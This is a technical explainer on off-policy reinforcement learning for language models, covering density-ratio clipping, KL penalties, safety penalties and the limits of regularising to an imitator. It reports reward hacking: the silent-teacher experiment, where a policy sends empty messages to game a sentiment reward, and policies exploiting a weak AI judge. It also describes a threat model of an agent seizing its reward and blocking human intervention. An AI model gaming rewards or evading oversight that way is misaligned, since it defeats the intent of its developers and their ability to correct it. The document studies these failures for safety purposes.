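When developers train models to reason, a program often checks the answers, so the reward is more reliable than a prediction of human preferences. But generating answers is slow, so the model usually learns from answers written by an older version of itself, which is the behaviour policy. In *Buffer Matters*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reuse stored good answers only from the three most recent training steps, because older ones make training unstable.

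One way to handle old answers is to weight them by density ratios, but the weights can vary enormously. Another is to skip the weights and fit the log density ratio directly to $A/\beta$, where the *advantage* $A$ measures how good an answer is compared with others to the same question. A method called OAPL does this, and its derivation aims at the usual exponential tilt. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, show that such methods generally aim at a different policy. Its density ratio $w$ satisfies

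$$\log w+\tau w=\frac A\beta,$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If $\tau$ is zero, this is the exponential tilt. If $\tau$ is positive, large advantages raise the probability much less, which is the pessimism in the paper's title. At $\tau=1$, the left-hand side is the ratio plus its logarithm, just as in Huang and colleagues' method. If $\tau$ is negative, the policy is more aggressive than the tilt.

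The sign of $\tau$ depends on how the method calculates advantages. OAPL's derivation subtracts a baseline estimated from a small group of answers, and Sakhi and colleagues prove that the resulting $\tau$ can't be positive. OAPL's developers got the method to work in practice by calculating the baseline with a much larger $\beta$ than the one in the penalty. This brings the advantage close to an answer's score minus the group's average, which pushes $\tau$ above zero and makes the method more cautious.

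Sakhi and colleagues make this deliberate by setting the advantage to the score minus the group's average plus $\beta$, which ensures that $\tau$ is at least 1. Suppose the old model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 tries, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. If we ignore sampling error in the average, the exponential tilt at $\beta=0.1$ raises the success rate to 96%, while the cautious target raises it to only 0.9%. At $\beta=0.01$, the rates are almost 100% and 8.9%. If the checker is always right, this caution only slows learning. It helps when a few lucky samples would otherwise dominate an update.

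They tested the change by training Qwen3-8B, an open model, on maths problems, with four answers per question. With answers from a model 32 steps old, their version stayed stable at $\beta=0.1$, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL collapsed at small values of $\beta$. Their version also did better with answers up to 256 steps old. However, they compared it with OAPL as derived, which uses one $\beta$ throughout, not with the adjusted version that OAPL's developers use. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the explanation of why the adjustment helps than for the new method being better than adjusted OAPL.

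The old model also moves forward during training, so limits relative to it compound, as they do when a policy improves in stages.

### Making unsafe responses rarer

Safety tuning needs large shifts in the other direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, subtract a penalty $C$ from the reward of any response labelled unsafe. Between an unsafe response and a safe one, the best policy's odds are then the reference odds multiplied by

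$$(\text{odds that people prefer the unsafe response})^{1/\beta}\;e^{-C/\beta}.$$

If people find the unsafe response more helpful by three to one and $\beta=0.1$, the first factor is about 59,000. A penalty of $C=2$ still cuts the odds of the unsafe response to about 1/8,200 of their original value. With $C=1$, the unsafe response would become more likely.

In practice, a very large $C$ makes training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues also edit the data. They swap the labels if people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and drop the pair if both responses are unsafe. The safe response is then labelled as preferred in every remaining pair that includes an unsafe one, so the policy that fits the data best would never give an unsafe response.

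The experiments tested the method on two small models, using about 27,000 training comparisons with safety labels. Other models judged the results. The new method gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than four alternatives. On the smaller model, the best penalty was about 30, and penalties of 40 or more did worse.

An odds cap that limits both increases and decreases would interfere with removing unsafe responses. With $\Gamma=10$, an unsafe response that the reference model gives 1% of the time could not fall below about 0.1%. A cap on increases alone would avoid this. If a fifth of the reference model's responses are unsafe, removing all of them and rescaling the rest makes each safe response only 1.25 times as likely, with a KL divergence of 0.22.

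### An explicit cap

There appears to be no published example of a language model trained under an explicit odds cap. The closest is a version of *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing the risk that a model reproduces copyrighted text. It compares the model with a safer one and requires, for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), that

$$p(\text{token})\le e^{k}\,p_{\text{safe}}(\text{token}).$$

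With $k=1$, no token can be more than 2.7 times as likely as under the safer model. This cap is on density ratios rather than odds, and it applies when the model generates text, not during training. The method's main version limits KL divergence instead, and the paper offers the cap for users who want a worst-case guarantee.

A developer could also cap the odds shift at $\Gamma$ with the ordinary KL penalty, by keeping rewards within a range of width $R$ and setting $\beta=R/\log\Gamma$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a cap of 1.5, this gives $\beta\approx2.5$, about 25 times the largest value that Sakhi and colleagues tested. The cap would hold exactly only for the policy that maximises the objective, which a trained network only approximates.

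## Long responses and multi-step agents: bounds that multiply with each step

The strict version of Anchored Decoding lets each token become at most 2.7 times as likely as under the safer model. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a 100-token answer can become about $10^{43}$ times as likely. With a smaller cap of 1.5 per token, the limit still grows to 58 over ten tokens and about $4\times10^{17}$ over 100. Holding a 1,000-token response to a factor of 10 would require limiting the increase in each token's probability to about 0.23%.

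The guarantees from earlier sections weaken at the same rate. If the reference model writes a disastrous response once in a million times, a cap of 1.5 per token puts the upper bound on the new model's probability of doing so above 100% once responses reach 35 tokens. The limit on lost value also weakens. An odds cap of 1.5 on a yes-or-no decision moves a probability by at most 10.1 percentage points, so the new policy can match the old one's choice at least 89.9% of the time. Over ten decisions, that guarantees identical choices in only 34% of sequences, and over 100 decisions in almost none.

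### How quickly the weights spread out

These limits describe the worst case, and few sequences come near it. For estimating a policy's value, the average squared weight matters more. For one yes-or-no decision with propensity $p$ and odds factor $\delta$, it is

$$1+\frac{p(1-p)(\delta-1)^2}{(\delta p+1-p)^2}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $\delta=1.5$, the average squared weight of one decision is 1.04. If all decisions are like this one and independent, the average squared weight of a whole sequence is 1.04 raised to the number of steps, which is about 50 for 100 steps and $10^{17}$ for 1,000. A log of 10,000 sequences is then worth about 200 sequences from the new policy if each has 100 steps, and far less than one if each has 1,000.

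In a sequence of 1,000 choices, the new policy picks the option that the shift favours about 600 times, while the old policy picks it about 500 times. The old policy picks it 600 or more times in only about one in seven billion sequences, so the log almost certainly contains no sequence that resembles the new policy's typical behaviour. The typical logged sequence has a weight of about one billionth.

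How fast the average squared weight grows depends on how many steps had more than one likely choice under the old policy. If the old policy chose the favoured option 99% of the time at every step, the average squared weight would be only 3 after 1,000 steps. Small shifts also increase it less than the worst case suggests. With even odds at each step and an odds factor of 1.10, the average squared weight is 10 after 1,000 steps, although the largest single weight is far above 10.

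### Three levels of weak support

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, survey this problem across fields from chemistry to climate science. They distinguish three levels of trouble:

- *Non-coverage*: the new process produces some sequences that the old one never could, so for those sequences the density ratio doesn't exist.
- *Thin overlap*: the ratio exists but has no upper limit, so estimates vary enormously.
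- *Singularity*: the two processes have no sequences in common, or no density to compare.

They warn against treating non-coverage as thin overlap. Truncating the weights makes the estimates look stable but can't supply outcomes that nobody recorded.

Chen and colleagues also state that a gap at a single step makes the two processes singular, but their proof shows only non-coverage. If the new policy takes an unlogged action 1% of the time at one step, the other 99% of its sequences may still overlap with the log. Repetition brings the processes close to singularity. With a 1% chance at every step, 63% of 100-step sequences contain at least one unlogged action, as do more than 99.99% of 1,000-step sequences.

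Chen and colleagues say that all three levels occur in language-model training. Non-coverage arises when a deployed agent encounters tool outputs or user behaviour that the logs never contained. Thin overlap arises in long responses, where whole-sequence weights become useless. They treat the user's intentions as a case of singularity, because a transcript doesn't record them. That seems closer to the case of the frightened callers, where the log left out something that affected both the decision and the outcome.

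### Full support, almost no coverage

A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a *softmax*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so positivity holds for every possible response. (It fails if developers sample with a rule that drops unlikely tokens, as many do.) Formally, responses of limited length don't have thin overlap either, because every ratio has a finite maximum, but a maximum of $10^{17}$ offers no practical protection.

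Full support also implies almost nothing about what the log contains. Even if only two tokens were plausible at each position, there would be about $10^{30}$ possible 100-token responses, and a log of a billion responses would include fewer than one in $10^{20}$ of them. Checking positivity was informative in the marriage study because some people had no chance of prison. Positivity always holds for a language model, so it is more useful to check whether the log contains responses similar enough to the new ones.

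Probability ratios are a poor guide to whether two policies have similar effects. Suppose the housing office's model opens 99% of its replies with "Hello" and 1% with "Hi", and tuning reverses this. "Hi" is now 99 times as likely, and the KL divergence is 4.5, but no tenant is worse off. Suppose instead that the model tells tenants they may not withhold rent, but leaves out "not" 1% of the time. If tuning raises that to 3%, the KL divergence is only 0.013, but three times as many tenants get advice that could lead to their eviction.

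A cap on density ratios would still limit the second kind of change, because it would stop the error from becoming more than a fixed number of times as likely. But harmless rewording counts against the same cap, so a cap loose enough to let the model change its style would also let it change its advice.

### When the context predicts the decision

Long inputs cause a separate problem for logs of human decisions. Suppose caseworkers escalate half of all reports and send a letter for the rest, and each report mentions or omits 100 independent details. Each detail appears in 60% of escalated reports and 40% of the others, so its presence multiplies the odds of escalation by 1.5 and its absence divides them by 1.5. One detail predicts the decision only slightly better than chance. But a typical escalated report has 60 of the details and lacks 40, which gives odds of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300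 to one. Given all the details, its propensity for escalation is 99.97%, while that of a typical report that got a letter is 0.03%.

Recording more of what caseworkers saw therefore makes exchangeability more plausible, because less is likely to be missing, but it weakens positivity, because it leaves fewer reports whose treatment was in doubt. The full text of a report is an extreme case, since it reveals the decision completely if it includes a caseworker's note that an inspector will attend on Tuesday.

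That note doesn't affect whether the landlord would have fixed the hazard, so an analyst can safely ignore it. More generally, the analyst can estimate propensities using only the parts of the text that also bear on the outcome. This restores some overlap but risks dropping a detail that mattered.

An incremental shift remains well defined in all these cases, but it barely changes the propensities. With $\delta=1.5$, a propensity of 0.03% rises to 0.045%. The same odds cap allows a 10-point change when the office knows little about a report, but almost no change when it knows a lot.

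### Clipping one token at a time

The most common way to limit each update in language-model training comes from *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). For each token in a logged response, let $\rho$ be the density ratio between the current model and the one that wrote the response, and let $A$ be the advantage. Training maximises the average of

$$\min\{\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\},$$

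where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. A popular variant called GRPO calculates the advantage by comparing several answers to the same question. According to *SAEPO* (2026), its standard setting is $\epsilon=0.2$.

If a token has a positive advantage, the formula stops rewarding further increases in its probability once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. Updates for other tokens can still push its probability past that point. Even if every token stayed below 1.2 times its earlier probability, the increases multiply, so a 1,000-token response could become $10^{79}$ times as likely.

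The clip also checks only the token that the old model sampled. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a one-sample view of how the model's choices have changed. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the clip restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little. They replace the ratio test with an estimate of a divergence such as *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The table compares a ratio clip, an odds cap and a total variation limit, which is set to 0.1 for illustration.

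| Limit | Lowest a 99% token may fall | Highest a 0.1% token may rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | 79.2% | 0.12% |
| Total variation at most 0.1 | 89% | 10.1% |
| Odds factor at most 1.2 | 98.8% | 0.12% |

Like the KL budget described earlier, the total variation limit helps a model learn rare but useful steps, as Qi and colleagues intend, but it also allows a rare token to become 101 times as likely. An odds cap is strict in both columns, though it would also multiply over a long response, as the other limits do.

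Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that PPO clipping also fails to limit a token that has a negative advantage and a ratio already far above 1.2. The formula uses the full ratio, so one such token can dominate an update. These ratios can come from numerical noise, because developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which sub-networks are used, and the token's probability can then differ between the two programs by a factor of 900. In the paper's tests, training was less stable with PPO clipping than with unclipped token ratios.

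### What a per-token limit can guarantee

Li and colleagues also calculate how large the error from token-by-token training can be. The training objective treats each token's ratio separately and doesn't account for how earlier changes alter the text the model goes on to complete. If the KL divergence at every token is at most $d$, the classical upper bound on the resulting error for a response of $T$ tokens is $T(T-1)d$. For 4,096 tokens and $d=0.0001$, the bound is about 1,677, which is too loose to be useful because the reward can't exceed 1.

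The paper's own best bound for this example is 4.1, about 400 times tighter. The paper describes such bounds as meaningful, but an error bound above 1 guarantees nothing when rewards run from 0 to 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the bound would drop below 1 only for responses shorter than about 1,000 tokens.

The paper proposes *masking*, which discards a whole response if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on maths problems, a threshold of 0.05 for the worst token, or 0.001 for the average across tokens, kept training stable. The worst-token threshold is 500 times the value in the paper's worked bound, so the experiment shows that masking stabilises training, but not that the guarantee applies. The paper acknowledges that discarding responses doesn't bring the two policies closer.

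Masking also favours short responses. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 100-token response has a 1% chance of being discarded and a 10,000-token response has a 63% chance. Li and colleagues offer versions that adjust for length.

### Clipping whole responses

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, applies one clip to each response. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios,

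$$s=\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in response $y$. Without this adjustment, a few tokens could swing the ratio wildly and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. The clip has to be very narrow. The GSPO runs in *SAEPO* allow $s$ to rise by 0.04% or fall by 0.03%.

Over 1,000 tokens, a rise of 0.04% per token compounds to a factor of 1.49, close to the odds factor of 1.5 in the housing office. But because the clip applies to an average, the allowed change for the whole response still grows exponentially with length. That change can also fall entirely on one token. In a 10,000-token answer, a single token could become 55 times as likely while all the others stay the same.

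Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, clip the ratio of each *prefix*, the response up to a given token. They start from an exact formula for how much a new policy improves on the old one $\mu$:

$$\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\sum_t r_t\,A_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the product of the token ratios up to and including token $t$, and $A_t$ is the advantage of that token if the old policy writes the rest. Later tokens need no correction because $A_t$ already averages over how the old policy would continue. Their clip allows $r_t-1-\log r_t$ to grow in proportion to $t$, so the largest permitted ratio grows roughly in line with length instead of exponentially.

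The next table gives the ratio at which each method stops rewarding further increases. The EPIC column assumes that the old model's tokens had a typical probability of 80%.

| Tokens | Token clip of 1.2 | GSPO | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8\times10^7$ | 1.04 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | $10^{79}$ | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | $10^{792}$ | 55 | 29 |
| 100,000 | $10^{7918}$ | $2\times10^{17}$ | 257 |

All of these ratios compare the model with the version that wrote the latest batch, so they multiply again over the course of training.

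Developers haven't settled on one approach. Li and colleagues report that Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld were trained with GSPO, and DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 with GRPO, which clips individual tokens. Li and colleagues compared the methods by training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on maths problems. They made eight updates from each batch of answers so that the policy would move away from the one that produced them. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

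| Method | What it clips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokens | 28.65% |
| GSPO | Whole responses | 32.84% |
| DAPO | Tokens, with a wider upper limit | 35.45% |
| EPIC | Prefixes | 39.34% |

Each figure averages three runs, but the researchers chose the best saved version of each model using the same test problems. They also left the rival methods at their published settings. DAPO's lead over GSPO shows that clipping whole responses isn't always better than clipping individual tokens. In a separate comparison, reusing the generator's choice of sub-networks during training raised token clipping's score from 33.98% to 36.43%, compared with 38.10% for EPIC. Part of the instability may therefore come from changes in which sub-networks process each token.

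The exact formula explains EPIC's design better than its results. The raw product causes sudden large updates, so EPIC takes its $t$-th root, which makes the weights inexact. Something similar is true of GSPO. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed GSPO's sequence weights but kept its clip, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The clip appears to restrain learning rather than help correct for old data.

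*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO can't distinguish the tokens that made an answer good from the rest, and that its tight limits may slow learning. *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets the limits by calibration instead of by hand, but when the calibration returns an infinite upper limit, the method stops clipping on that side.

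### Learning without the product

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie study a broad class of updates that learn from another policy's responses. They prove that only two kinds can leave the best policy unchanged once they reach it. One weights each response by the full product of its token ratios, and the other uses a KL penalty and subtracts the right baseline.

The second kind works because of the exponential tilt. By the earlier formula for the reward, the best policy's penalised reward, $r(y)-\beta\log\{\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\}$, is the same for every response to a given prompt, so subtracting its average over any set of those responses leaves zero. The updates therefore stop once the model reaches the best policy, whichever policy generated the logged responses, and the algorithm uses no product of ratios.

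The method still needs coverage, though. The paper's error bound grows with the square root of $1+C$, where $C$ is the sum over all steps of the chi-squared divergence between the texts the new policy reaches and those in the log. In the example with even odds and $\delta=1.5$, $C$ is about 1,200 after 100 steps and $3\times10^{18}$ after 1,000. The exponential growth has moved from the algorithm into its assumptions about coverage. The bound describes the worst case, and real training may do much better.

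That bound also requires all-policy coverage, but lowering the baseline by a small constant reduces the requirement to single-policy coverage. Lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding some imitation of the log, and the constant shrinks as data accumulate, like the penalty in pessimistic policy learning.

The argument also assumes that each action fully determines the next state. This holds when a model writes one response, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. It fails for an agent that emails a landlord and waits for a reply. The same email may lead to a repair one day and no reply the next, so the penalised reward varies by chance, and the updates can move the model away from the best policy.

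### What the remedies give up

Capping the density ratio of the whole sequence restores the guarantee and can preserve most of the improvement. In the example with even odds, suppose a policy may make no 100-step sequence more than ten times as likely. Dividing that allowance equally among the steps would raise the average number of good choices from 50 to only 51. A quantilizer that ranks whole sequences and keeps the top tenth averages about 59. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 at every step averages 60, but it can make a sequence 83 million times as likely.

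The difference grows with length. Over 1,000 steps, the quantilizer averages about 528 good choices and the stepwise shift averages 600. The gain under a fixed whole-sequence cap grows only with the square root of the length, so the cap rules out a policy that is slightly better at every step of a long sequence.

Best-of-10 sampling has the same cap of 10 for a response of any length. For an agent, it would have to choose among ten complete runs, which doesn't work when the runs include actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a landlord. Choosing the best of ten at each of 20 turns avoids this problem, but the caps multiply to $10^{20}$.

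Another remedy compares how often two policies visit each state, ignoring the paths that led there. If the steps in the example don't affect one another, a good choice has a ratio of 1.2 however long the sequence is, and the average squared weight stays at 1.04. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) uses such ratios to adapt simulated robots to new tasks. Its method sets the ratio to zero wherever the log has no data, and still needs clipping and a chi-squared penalty to keep the estimates stable.

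This approach depends on states that recur, as a robot's positions do. A language model's state is the entire text so far, which almost never recurs, so its state ratio is the same as the prefix ratio and the approach offers no improvement. Chen and colleagues add that ratios of long-run visits can be used to estimate long-run averages, but not the chance of a particular event within a fixed time.

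Treating larger units as actions also reduces the number of factors to multiply. With a cap of 1.5, an agent that makes 20 choices can change a sequence's probability by a factor of at most about 3,300, however many words each choice takes. Grouping responses by meaning also helps, because the ratio for a group is an average of its members' ratios and so can't exceed the largest of them. A switch from "Hello" to "Hi" no longer counts as a change, since both are in the same group.

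Grouping gives up control over what the policy does within each group. "Write to the landlord" covers both a polite reminder and a threat, and if the new policy writes more threats, the logged results of writing no longer apply. Grouping by meaning would also have to separate responses that differ only by a "not".

Whole turns are a natural unit for agents, but they don't remove the problem either. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares an objective that treats each turn as one action with one that corrects each token separately. It proves an upper bound on the gap between them that grows roughly with the square of the turn's length. Both objectives average over the conversations that the old policy reached, so neither accounts for the new policy leading users into different ones.

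If the log can't determine a policy's value, an analyst can report a range of possible values, which is called *partial identification*. If outcomes run from 0 to 1 and a share $m$ of the new policy's sequences include at least one unlogged action, the analyst can, with enough data, estimate what the remaining sequences contribute. The true value is at least that much and at most $m$ more. If the policy takes an unlogged action 1% of the time at each step, the range is 0.01 wide for a single decision, 0.63 wide for 100, and covers nearly every possible value for 1,000.

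Assuming that similar actions have similar results would narrow the range, but in text, a one-word difference can break that assumption. Chen and colleagues list sharp ranges for whole sequences as an open problem and note that multiplying single-step ranges doesn't produce them.

The remaining option is to collect new data. Wan and colleagues regularly have the current model retry the questions it used to fail. This replaces stale answers with fresh ones and needs no weights. Their full method improved on GRPO by an average of 12.5%. Retrying suits maths problems, where a wrong answer does no harm, but in a hospital or a housing office it means trying the new policy on people before anyone can tell from the log whether it is safe.

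## Regularising to an imitation of people: when the baseline is only an estimate

All the limits so far measure a policy's departure from a reference policy. When people made the logged decisions, the office has only a model of those people, so any limit measures departure from the model. The same is true of language models, whose usual reference policy is a network trained largely to predict text that people wrote. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that using a model in place of the people can remove the protection a KL limit seems to give.

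### Close to the model, far from the people

Their simplest example has two possible actions. People never take one of them, a model of those people gives it a small probability, and the learned policy copies the model. In the housing office, caseworkers never answer a gas leak with a standard letter. Suppose the office's model of them gives the letter a probability of 0.001. The KL divergence between caseworkers and model, averaged over what the caseworkers do, is only 0.001, and the policy's divergence from the model is zero. But the policy's divergence from the caseworkers is infinite, because it sometimes sends the letter and they never do.

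KL divergence depends on which policy's actions it is averaged over. Training a predictive model minimises a divergence averaged over what people do. Giving 0.1% probability to something they never do adds almost nothing to the loss, while giving zero probability to something they later do makes the loss infinite. The safety of a learned policy depends on a divergence averaged over what the policy does, which training the model doesn't control.

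Incremental shifts have the same weakness. Multiplying odds leaves a propensity of zero at zero, but only if the estimate is zero too. With an estimate of 0.001 and an odds factor of 10, the new probability is

$$\frac{10\times0.001}{10\times0.001+0.999}\approx0.0099,$$

so the software would send a letter in response to about one gas leak in 100. Measured from the model, this obeys an odds cap of 10. Measured from the caseworkers, no finite cap would allow it, and the log has no data on what happens to tenants who get the letter.

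### How estimates acquire false support

*False support* is probability that an estimate gives to actions outside the true support. It often comes from smoothing, which moves some probability from actions in the data to actions missing from it. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) analyses an imitator that mixes observed frequencies with a fixed prior distribution. With $N$ examples and $A$ possible actions, the prior's share is $A/(N+A)$. If the prior is uniform, an action that nobody took gets a probability of $1/(N+A)$. With two possible actions and 998 gas leaks, all escalated, the letter would get a probability of 0.001. Ten times as many leaks would cut it to about 0.0001. For a new kind of hazard with no examples, it would be 0.5.

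Language models smooth without an explicit formula. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe a model as a mixture of the true distribution of next words and a nearly uniform one. The nearly uniform part is there because the training loss would be infinite if a word appeared that the model gave zero probability. They also show how one error leads to others, using a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once smoothing makes it pick a word that never followed those four in its data, the next context is unfamiliar too, and the model produces nonsense.

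Usually nobody knows which probabilities should be zero, because there is no list of most things that people would never do. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an exception. The program that prepares training text splits each string into tokens in only one way. Even "Hello, world" has hundreds of other possible splits, and the model gives all of them some probability although they never occur in training data. Since the splitting rule is known, developers can set those probabilities to zero, and Vieira and colleagues prove that this always brings the model closer to the true distribution. The office could likewise set the probability of a letter for a gas leak to zero, because the law rules it out.

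Deleting every unlikely option isn't a good substitute. After the words "My name", the language model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96%. A common rule that keeps only the most likely words, up to 95% of the total probability, would delete "was" along with the nonsense.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that common models of expert behaviour become overconfident in situations far from the demonstrations. A KL penalty then ties the learned policy to a nearly arbitrary action, which can make training unstable.

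### What an ideal imitator has to leave open

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*. The imitator forecasts the next action by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every program that could predict it. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which is then adjusted according to how well the program predicted people's past actions.

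Now consider an event that has never happened before, such as a report of a gas leak and a flood at the same address. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program that predicts people's actions. Build a twin that makes identical predictions until the event happens and from then on predicts actions that score highly on the proxy reward.
2. The twin needs some extra code, of $\Delta$ bits, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
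3. Until the event, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event happens, the twins together therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.
5. A policy that switches to these high-scoring actions can then make no course of action more than $2^\Delta$ times as likely as the imitator does.

The KL divergence from the imitator $\xi$ is therefore limited too:

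$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta\ln2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies its argument, $U$ is the proxy reward and $E$ is the event. The twin searches for a policy that scores above a target $v$. It uses the product of $v$ and $\xi(h)$ to determine when to stop, where $\xi(h)$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ accounts for the search code.

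Suppose $\Delta$ is 20 bits, so the twins hold about a millionth of the weight. Switching completely then uses at most 13.9 nats of KL divergence (measured with natural logarithms), however long the policy keeps optimising afterwards. A smaller budget doesn't rule out a switch, since by the earlier calculation a KL budget of 1 nat lets a one-in-a-million behaviour happen 9.5% of the time. The policy can also save the whole budget by imitating people until the event happens, then use all of it.

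The bound holds whether or not people would ever behave this way. To conclude that the result is dangerous, we must also assume that near-maximal proxy reward requires harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that takes control of its own reward and prevents people from intervening. They don't think another divergence would solve the problem. They prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the proxy become more likely, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one.

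### Why more data barely helps

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound either. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of elapsed time.

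Their proof uses the event of reaching a particular step. After a million steps, step $10^{100}$ is still ahead, and a short program can specify it. But no agent will run that long, so the proof doesn't show that simple surprises will occur within an agent's lifetime. The practical case rests on experience. Self-driving cars, for example, keep meeting unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

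Real networks differ from the ideal imitator in ways that could weaken the result. Solomonoff induction counts a program's length but not its running time, so a twin may contain a search that no computer could finish. A network that does limited computation per word couldn't represent that search. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that networks generalise well because they roughly favour short programs. They accept that this doesn't guarantee the theorem applies to networks, so they also ran an experiment.

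### A teacher who stops talking

The experiment used the open language model Mixtral-8x7B in its base version, which only predicts text. A learned policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After every student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. The reference policy was Mixtral playing the teacher.

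With a fixed penalty per token, either the policy found a high-scoring strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy that couldn't exceed a total KL budget per episode. They did three training runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward.

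With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Because empty turns use few tokens, the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one episode, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral gave further ones a high probability, so continuing added very little. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost the whole budget moving towards the same pattern but only partly succeeded.

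In paired comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time, and better than the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length but kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty turns became more common under the 20-nat budget and stayed about as common under the 10-nat budget. A low divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation.

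The experiment confirms that an optimiser can find a simple pattern that is unlikely under the imitator, incur a penalty once for starting it, and then continue with almost no further penalty. It doesn't test the theorem's claim about unprecedented events. It also doesn't show that high-scoring policies are simple in general, since silence scored well only because of how this reward worked.

It is also unclear how much of the silence came from false support. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 looks like this, and infer that the policy was more than 10 nats from human behaviour. But if only half of a policy's conversations fit the pattern, and one in 22,000 human conversations did too, the divergence could be as low as 4.3 nats. Mixtral also learned from general text, which may include broken transcripts with many empty turns. The experiment did not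 include a comparison policy that was kept close to human teachers.

### Later evidence on KL penalties

The silent-teacher experiment appears to have no published replication, but related results point the same way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with a weak AI judge, with KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 and with no penalty. According to a stronger judge, all the policies exploited the weak one to a similar degree. The penalties may have been too small, since even the largest allows the 22,000-fold odds shift calculated earlier if rewards span one point.

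A stronger penalty can cause harm if the reference model behaves badly. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training reduced reward hacking, but raising the penalty to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used KL regularisation, but models can be trained without it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a reinforcement-learning run with the KL penalty set to zero and calls the shape of the resulting curve healthy.

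A commenter in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty mainly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to constrain a model's longer-term plans. The silent teacher is consistent with this, since each empty turn came to add little to the penalty while the whole conversation was bizarre. A reader replying to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, proposes penalising unusual summaries of a conversation as well as unusual tokens. Nobody in that discussion had tested the idea.

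### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a reference policy, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), that underestimates how likely people are to take each action. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates. A model belongs if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

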